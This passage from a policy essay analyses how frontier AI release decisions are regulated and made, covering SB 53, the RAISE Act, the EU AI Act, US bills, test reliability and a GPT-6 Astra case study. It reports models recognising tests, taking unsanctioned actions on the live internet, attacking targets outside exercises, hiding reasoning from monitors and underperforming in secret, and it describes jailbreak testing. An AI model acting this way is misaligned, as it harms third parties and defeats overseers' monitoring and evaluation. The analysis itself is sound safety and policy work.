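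No finding under SB 53 forces a company to hold back a model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours. The law is most useful for release decisions because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a company commits in its framework not to release models above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, and they may amend their frameworks as long as they publish and justify the changes.

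The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban, which left the decision to release with the developer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. They will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

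Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor could establish that a company skipped its own release procedure, but because the audits are annual, this might happen months after the launch.

### The federal rule with waivers

Federal agencies face a stricter default for the AI they use themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A tool that flags benefit claims as fraudulent would usually qualify. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and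 a way to appeal.

If a high-impact system does not meet one of these practices, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies track their waivers and report them to OMB.

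This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since a missing impact assessment is enough to switch off the fraud tool and nobody has to show that it harms claimants. But the rule requires certain practices without setting a maximum level of risk, so a tool with a high error rate could pass if a thorough assessment describes it. The official who grants waivers is also outside the project team but inside the agency. A benefits agency that badly wants its fraud tool can therefore waive the requirements, and OMB would normally find out afterwards.

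### The European Union's acceptance test and power of recall

The EU combines a developer's own decision with a regulator who can override it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets out the procedure:

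1. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. For risks outside the code's own list, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is justified.
3. It compares the model with these criteria, adding a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.
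4. If any risk, or the overall risk, is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The size of the safety margin can change a release decision. Suppose a developer decides that a risk is unacceptable once a model helps novices complete 20% of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks, and the measured figure is 15%. If earlier tests gave results up to six points too low, a six-point margin raises the figure to 21%, and the developer cannot release the model. A four-point margin raises it to only 19%, which would allow release. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not say how large, so the developer's choice of margin could easily determine whether the model is released.

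Developers send the EU's AI Office a report before they place a model on the market. In the report, they justify their decision, describe the conditions under which the justification would fail, and say whether outsiders influenced the decision. The code also protects independent evaluators who study a model after release. A developer may not normally delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This limit is clearer than the terms Transluce and Apollo describe.

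Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers through the AI Office. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai, that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Act allows the Commission to demand safeguards. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate.

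The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after reports about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, regulators could not use the strongest veto now in force against the kind of incident that made them want to use it.

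Most of the EU's controls on ordinary AI systems in hospitals and banks have yet to take effect. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of the contact point that the Act requires.

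### Bills in Congress and Amodei's proposals

No US law gives the federal government a general power to block a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

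| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

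Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up every model awaiting approval. If the regulator instead had to act to stop a model, the same delays would let models through. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. President Trump would have to sign any bill that passes, or Congress would have to override his veto.

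Amodei's proposals overlap with these bills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. If adopted, these proposals would allow a veto earlier than most release rules do, which matters because a model that helps with research inside the company can do harm without ever being released.

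### Antitrust, capture, delay and capacity

Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The antitrust risk is a problem for voluntary arrangements, such as an agreement among the accord's signatories to release nothing that a shared auditor had rejected. It is a much weaker objection to a statute, because a company that obeys a regulator's order has not made an agreement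 with its competitors.

Opponents also suspect that large companies ask for regulation because small ones cannot afford it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small firms, as SB 53 largely does through its revenue threshold. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A fixed threshold that at first applied only to the leading companies would then also burden firms trying to catch up.

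Politicians can also capture a regulator. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office asked staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. All three bills would put the new regulator in that department. A president who could influence its decisions could have a critic's model delayed or a friend's approved without proper scrutiny. Published criteria, written reasons and appeal to a court would make this harder, though a court case can easily outlast a model's commercial life.

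Outside assessors face milder pressures, such as the hope of more work or a job. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating assessors and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed, but accept that a complete ban on past connections is impractical because so few people have the expertise.

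A regulator can err in the opposite direction from a developer, by being too cautious. The public blames it for a disaster it allowed but seldom notices a useful product it delayed. If the telephone company's regulator gave benefits only half their true weight, it would require constraints above a 1.3% chance of failure and refuse any release above 6%. At 8%, it would refuse a constrained release worth 2. Decision deadlines would help, as would reserving refusals for severe harms. The EU mostly avoids delay by letting developers proceed and intervening later, but that leaves it with little power over a model whose weights are already public.

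The most immediate practical difficulty is a shortage of staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. After the Hugging Face incident, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

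Governments can recruit better than this. The chairs cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which used higher pay and faster hiring to attract experts from leading developers, even though it had no regulation to enforce. A regulator could also rely on embedded assessors, if they were free to send it their full findings. But even a regulator with several hundred experts would get much of its evidence from tests that the developer designed and ran, so a veto is useful only to the extent that those results are reliable.

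## Whether test results are reliable enough to decide on

All four views depend on test results, but to different degrees. A fixed threshold works only if a measurement can show which side of it a system is on, and an expected-value rule needs a failure probability that is roughly right. A safety case depends less on any one test, because its writers can admit that the test is weak and rely on something else, such as monitoring. Supporters of outside review hope that independent reviewers will produce better evidence, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's results may end up reading the same weak evidence, though more sceptically.

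For the telephone company the disagreement is fairly minor, since anyone can count leaked addresses. For frontier models it matters much more.

### Measurements near a threshold

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it sometimes comes from only a few successful attempts, or from an estimate where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread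 between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours and measures 20. If that measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours, so the developer cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. That error is acceptable for planning security work a year ahead but too large for deciding on a release this week.

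Tests also saturate when models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish a model just over a threshold from one far beyond it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August 2026, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The measurements are therefore getting worse as models approach developers' thresholds.

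### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims, with hedges such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". To support the claim that Anthropic has not missed any severe, pervasive misalignment in the models, the report draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of how they behave.

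One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the behavioural assessment loses much of its value, while the other evidence for Anthropic's conclusion loses less. Supporters of safety cases want this flexibility, but it also makes it harder to say what result would have changed the conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

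That last doubt is the most damaging for a release decision. Suppose an executive initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is higher than "low". If Anthropic's methods would give a "low" rating to 90% of models that deserve it and also to 70% of riskier ones, a "low" rating should reduce that chance only to about 16%. If the methods gave a "low" rating to only 10% of the riskier models, the chance would fall below 3%. These numbers are invented, but a rating is weak evidence if it would probably have been the same either way. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also provides little evidence about the next model.

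METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider's access therefore corrected the public account, in the direction one would expect if a company chooses what to publish. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They used no evidence beyond Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, though it did neither.

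METR had much better access when it looked at automated research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the August report understated the acceleration. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

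The threshold for accelerated progress is a doubling, and METR estimates about a doubling on a narrower measure. No pass mark can settle a case this close. Better access did not settle it either. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the public assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

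*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is the wrong way round. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. That seems right as a long-term aim, but it does not help much with a launch next month, and the November redactions show how far it conflicts with commercial secrecy.

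Outside review has improved the arguments more than the measurements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for Anthropic's planned changes. In its June progress report, METR (2026) explains that it has also come to prefer periodic assessments of a whole company to testing one model at its public release. Periodic assessments probably give a better view of the company's overall risk, but whoever signs off on a particular launch may be relying on a review that is several months old.

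### Models that suspect a test

Test results predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during the test. Frontier models can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that this awareness might weaken the alignment assessment.

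The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and published results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

Suppose testers run a model like this 1,000 times and see no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. But only 40 of those runs contained no thought of a test, and 40 runs without misbehaviour give an upper bound of 7.5%. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves in half of those 40 runs and in none of the other 960. The testers would see 20 failures in 1,000, or 2%, and the model would pass if the limit were 3%.

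AISI's figure is close to a worst case. A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. The model may also have the same thought when it works for ordinary customers, in which case the tests represent real use quite well. The figure shows that the problem could be large, but not how much the thought changed the model's behaviour.

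The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Suppose a developer tests two models in a sandbox, a closed environment, and counts how often each uses credentials it was not given. The older model does so in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 3%.

With a 5% pass mark, the newer model passes and the older one fails. Over a few hundred scenarios, the drop is too large to be noise, but it could come from better training, from the newer model recognising the test, or from both. The developer could check whether the newer model's written reasoning mentions a test, but finding no mention would be only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise it, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

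In an AISI test of hacking skill, Mythos 5 was given real internet access, with its cyber safeguards off, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%. AISI and Anthropic both later found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because the models knew someone was evaluating them.

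Test awareness weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail. If a model misbehaves 40% of the time in a sandbox, it has a real problem, unless it misbehaved only because it took the test for an exercise. At a rate of 3%, the model may still have a problem that the test cannot detect. Failing to meet a fixed threshold can still be a good reason to block a release, but meeting it should count for less, and whoever approves the release needs some other reason for confidence.

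### A pass that depends on a setting

Ordinary systems have a simpler version of this problem, in which the result changes because somebody adjusts the system. Suppose the telephone company checks identity by comparing a customer's selfie with a photo on file. The software gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the customer if the score is above an operating threshold that the company can change. The auditor considers the system fair if wrongful rejection rates for customers under 65 and those 65 and over differ by at most three percentage points, and rates of accepting impostors by at most one.

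| Score needed for a match | Genuine customers rejected (under 65 / 65 and over) | Impostors accepted (under 65 / 65 and over) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4% / 6% | 1% / 4% | Passes on rejections, fails on impostors |
| 0.75 | 5% / 12% | 0.5% / 1% | Fails on rejections, passes on impostors |

An auditor who measured only rejections would approve the system at a setting of 0.70. If the fraud team raised the setting to 0.75 after a bad week, the system would fail the same criterion even though no one had retrained it.

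Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, uses facial recognition systems to argue that a system can look acceptable on one metric and still be too unstable to deploy. The paper's measure of instability starts from a fairness disagreement index, or FDI, which is higher when different fairness metrics give more conflicting verdicts on a system. If $t$ is the operating threshold, the instability is

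$$TSZ = \left|\frac{\partial\, FDI}{\partial t}\right|.$$

A high value means that a small change to the setting would greatly change how much the metrics disagree. Alsayed combines it with the gaps between groups in false acceptances ($\Delta FPR$) and false rejections ($\Delta FNR$) into a deployment assurance score:

$$DAS = 1-\left(w_1\,FDI+w_2\,\Delta FPR+w_3\,\Delta FNR+w_4\,TSZ\right),$$

where the weights add up to 1.

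The idea is sound, but the score depends on the scale used for similarity scores. Suppose the index rises from 0.10 to 0.25 between the two settings in the table. The instability is then about 0.15/0.05, or 3, and with equal weights the system scores 0.17 at the higher setting. If the software expressed the same similarity scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the instability would be 0.03 and the system would score 0.91. Anyone using the formula would first have to fix the scale, and also the weights, which Alsayed assigned by judgement. Because the score is a weighted average, a system can also score 0.91 while wrongly rejecting one in eight older customers.

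A cruder rule would provide most of the benefit. The auditor could require the system to pass at every setting the company might plausibly use, and the approver could write that range of settings into the sign-off. The selfie check would then fail, because it misses one criterion or the other at every setting tested.

### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

Whoever decides on a release needs a default for when test results are inconclusive. Alsayed's framework provides a graded default: a moderately unstable system stays in use with restrictions and closer oversight, an uncertain one needs reassessment before deployment continues, a very unstable one is restricted and escalated to a higher level of governance, and an unsafe or poorly governed one stays blocked. Alsayed intends these states to guide human judgement, which is also needed to interpret words like "moderate".

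The costs of the possible defaults are easier to see in the telephone company's calculation. Suppose its tests cannot show whether the agent has a 1% or a 15% chance of a serious failure over three months. The company could proceed with a full release, release narrowly with the agent unable to read out addresses or payment details, or hold the release. It could also treat the threshold as crossed and add the safeguards it would require for a dangerous agent. Say that means a member of staff approves every disclosure, which costs 5 and removes 90% of the failure chance. In units of $100,000, the results are:

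| Default | If the chance of failure is 1% | If it is 15% | Cost when the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed | 4.8 | 2 | 3.2 for safeguards a safe agent did not need |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 8 in lost benefit from a safe agent |
| Release narrowly | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 in lost benefit, or a loss of 1.5 if the agent is dangerous |
| Proceed | 8 | −20 | A loss of 20 |

The best choice depends on how likely the company thinks the dangerous case is. Below about 12% it should proceed, between 12% and 17% it should release narrowly, and above 17% it should treat the threshold as crossed. Holding is never the best choice here, but only because the company has safeguards that work. Without them, treating the threshold as crossed means holding, and a narrow release is best up to 79%.

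Holding is more attractive if further tests can settle whether the agent is dangerous. If one more month of tests would do so, the company would lose a third of the benefit from a safe agent, leaving 5.3, and would avoid releasing a dangerous one. With no special safeguards available, holding is then the best choice once the chance that the agent is dangerous exceeds about 12%. Holding is much worse when no test could settle the question. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological misuse ended with ambiguous results, so a company that had held a model for it would have been no closer to a decision.

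Higher stakes also favour holding. If a failure were ten times as bad, proceeding would lose 10 even with the safer agent. Treating the threshold as crossed would then be best only if the chance of the dangerous case was below about 11%. Above that, the company should hold. For a frontier model, limiting release to vetted customers reduces the risk that criminals misuse it, but does little about what a misaligned model might do inside the company that built it.

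When in doubt, developers have mostly treated the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did when it could not rule out a higher level of capability. This is a reasonable default when the safeguards exist, and the consequences are relatively minor when it is wrong. AGO's gate never promotes a version whose results are "not evaluable", so a person has to decide those cases and still needs a rule for doing so.

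The default decision when test results are inconclusive also affects how good the tests will be. If the default is to release, a developer in a hurry to launch gains nothing from a more accurate test, which could only delay the release. A cautious default, such as adding expensive safeguards or holding the release, gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because a convincing pass would save money. But it also gives the developer a reason to prefer tests that its models can easily pass, so a cautious default works best when someone else chooses the tests.

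## Whether conditions on a release keep the risk down

The cautious defaults compared above mostly depend on working safeguards. A developer that releases a system narrowly, or treats a threshold as crossed and adds protections, relies on those conditions to remove enough of the risk. Conditions can limit several things, and each kind tends to fail differently.

| What the condition limits | Example at the telephone company | How it can fail |
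|---|---|---|
| Users | Only customers who have passed the identity check can reach the agent | Someone uses a stolen account |
| Uses | The agent answers billing questions only | Customers ask about other things and it answers |
| Functions | The agent can explain a bill but cannot read out an address | A later update gives it another route to the same data |
| Scale | A tenth of customers take part | The company expands before anyone has studied the results |
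| Time | The trial ends after three months | Someone renews it out of habit |
| Human approval | A member of staff completes every sale | Staff approve everything |
| Monitoring | An engineer searches the transcripts every week | The search misses a leak, or finds it too late |

A limit on functions is usually the most dependable, because an agent that cannot retrieve an address cannot leak one, however cleverly someone asks. Monitoring is much weaker than it sounds. If a monitor covers a share $c$ of all use, detects a share $r$ of the failures there, and stops a share $s$ of those in time, the share of the risk that remains is

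$$k = 1 - c\,r\,s.$$

With 90% coverage, 90% detection and 60% of detected failures stopped in time, $k$ is 0.51, so about half the risk remains. Monitoring may still be worthwhile because it takes little away from users. If it keeps 95% of the benefit of a full release in the telephone company's calculation, it is the best option when the chance of a serious failure is between about 0.5% and 6.6%. Between 6.6% and 12%, the company does better to remove the agent's access to addresses and payment details. Above 12%, it should not release the agent at all.

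### Turning a vague condition into a testable one

Suppose the sign-off for the telephone company's agent includes the condition "human oversight of contract sales". Nobody could establish that the company had broken it. A version that someone can check might look like this:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of sales |
| Measure | A member of staff speaks to the customer before any contract starts. Each month the risk team adds 20 unsuitable contracts for invented customers to the queue, and staff must reject at least 18. |
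| Deadline | The first results are due 30 days after launch, and then monthly |
| Evidence | Call records matched to contracts, plus the results for the invented customers, which the risk team keeps |
| Revocation | The agent loses its contract function the same day if a contract starts without a call, if staff reject fewer than 18, or if the results are more than two days late. Only the head of operations can restore it. |

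The check uses invented customers because a call record shows only that a call took place. Staff who catch 95% of unsuitable contracts would pass about 92% of the time, and staff who catch 70% would pass less than 4% of the time. If the company required 19 rejections, the first group would fail about a quarter of the time, and the head of operations would soon ignore the result. Late results count as a failure because otherwise a team with bad results could keep the function by not reporting them.

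### GPT-6 Astra, from pause to release

OpenAI went from a dangerous finding about GPT-6 Astra to a conditional release in 27 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet a new security standard and began monitoring every internal use of the model as an agent.

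On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. On 1 September OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold but that the safeguards were sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

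OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It planned to start with a limited set of organisations and add all paying ChatGPT users, its programming interface (API) and Amazon's cloud "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The Amazon version was available by 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The limit on scale therefore lasted at most five days, which is probably too short to learn how often a product does something rare and harmful, though long enough to notice that it is crashing.

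OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, contains the findings and a public summary of the safeguards report. The full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to launch. The main findings and the conditions that answered them were:

| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system | Filters block large-scale vulnerability research and chained attacks for anyone outside a programme for vetted security users. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of the model's refusals. |
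| It reached the High level in biology and chemistry | Refusals and filters apply to everyone, with wider access for vetted research organisations |
| It sometimes exceeded its authority in simulated work | A monitor reads its reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task |
| It caused unwanted outcomes in 3.4% of deliberately tricky office tasks | It must ask the user before certain consequential steps |
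| It had become harder to monitor | OpenAI had no plans to offer a mode without written reasoning, but otherwise disclosed the problem and promised more research |
| It suspected tests more often than its predecessor | None, though OpenAI disclosed this as a limit on its evidence |

The cyber finding is well supported. Without expert guidance, Astra broke into a browser build in 29 hours. That build turned out to lack some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges from the security lab Irregular, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI therefore had strong reason to restrict Astra's cyber functions and some reason to think it did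 not need to withhold the whole model.

In the office tasks, a rule to ask the user for approval first cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra was already more careful, and asking first would evidently not have prevented most of the mistakes it still made.

### The weakness that OpenAI disclosed and shipped

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In one set of tests, researchers told models how to word this reasoning, for example to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with that much control over its reasoning could in principle leave out thoughts that would alert the monitors. Astra can also do more than Sol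 without written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes this way. For Sol, the equivalent was problems that take 3.6 minutes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI released the model anyway because Astra had done better than Sol in alignment tests. In one test, agents working on very hard hacking exercises could cheat by attacking nearby infrastructure they had no permission to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none.

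A lack of misbehaviour in tests is limited evidence that a model will behave well after release. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. AISI also built simulations of difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might behave better in reality, but the result shows that a model with no failures on one test can still fail a similar one. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI added a note to the card that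 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The monitor still works against conspicuous actions. When researchers ordered Astra to attack the forbidden infrastructure, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Monitors did much worse when researchers told the model to underperform secretly, and OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitoring may therefore protect customers fairly well against actions such as deleting their files. Missed underperformance is a more serious problem for people testing the next model, because they need to know whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects the model's actual ability.

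OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models are aligned. Transformer objects that nobody outside the company knows what the limit is. The promise also has no measure, deadline or named owner. OpenAI could fix this by choosing a test and a number. For example, it could refuse to release any model that controls its reasoning more than 30% of the time on the test above. If OpenAI had adopted that rule after testing Sol, it would have blocked Astra's release. The number may be wrong, and one test is a crude measure of monitorability, but OpenAI would have had to argue openly for an exception.

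### Evidence that conditions hold

The best evidence concerns the restrictions on cyber functions. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, a level of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. At that level, it also completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. The restrictions thus greatly reduce what an ordinary user can get, while vetted defenders keep most of what they need.

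Those figures are for people who ask openly. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Without the filters that normally surround the model, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms then attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them. Its internal testers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The firms had limited time, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is only modest evidence about what determined attackers will find in a year.

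A safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending the account after three blocked attempts lowers that chance to 14%, as long as the attacker cannot open another account. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse, and individuals with Daybreak Blue access must turn on stronger account security. The security requirement is testable because anyone who does not meet it automatically gets standard access.

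Clear instructions to the model also help, and they are easy to add. In AISI's simulations, the rate of attacks on outside targets fell from 12% to 0.4% (two runs in 500) when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. AISI published a further evaluation on 28 September that again found unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

The most serious incidents of the summer happened during testing, so they provide little evidence about how well conditions on customers work. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in AISI's hacking test while running in configurations that customers could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards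 at the time would have prevented it. If so, the safeguards were good enough but did not apply where the harm occurred. A list of release conditions should therefore state who is exempt, including the developer's own staff and outside testers, and what protects everyone else when those people use the model.

OpenAI's monitor for customers has similar gaps. It runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can be over before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot pause the task. What the monitor can do depends on the product through which a customer reaches the model, so someone has to check the conditions again for each new product.

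### The cost of interrupted work

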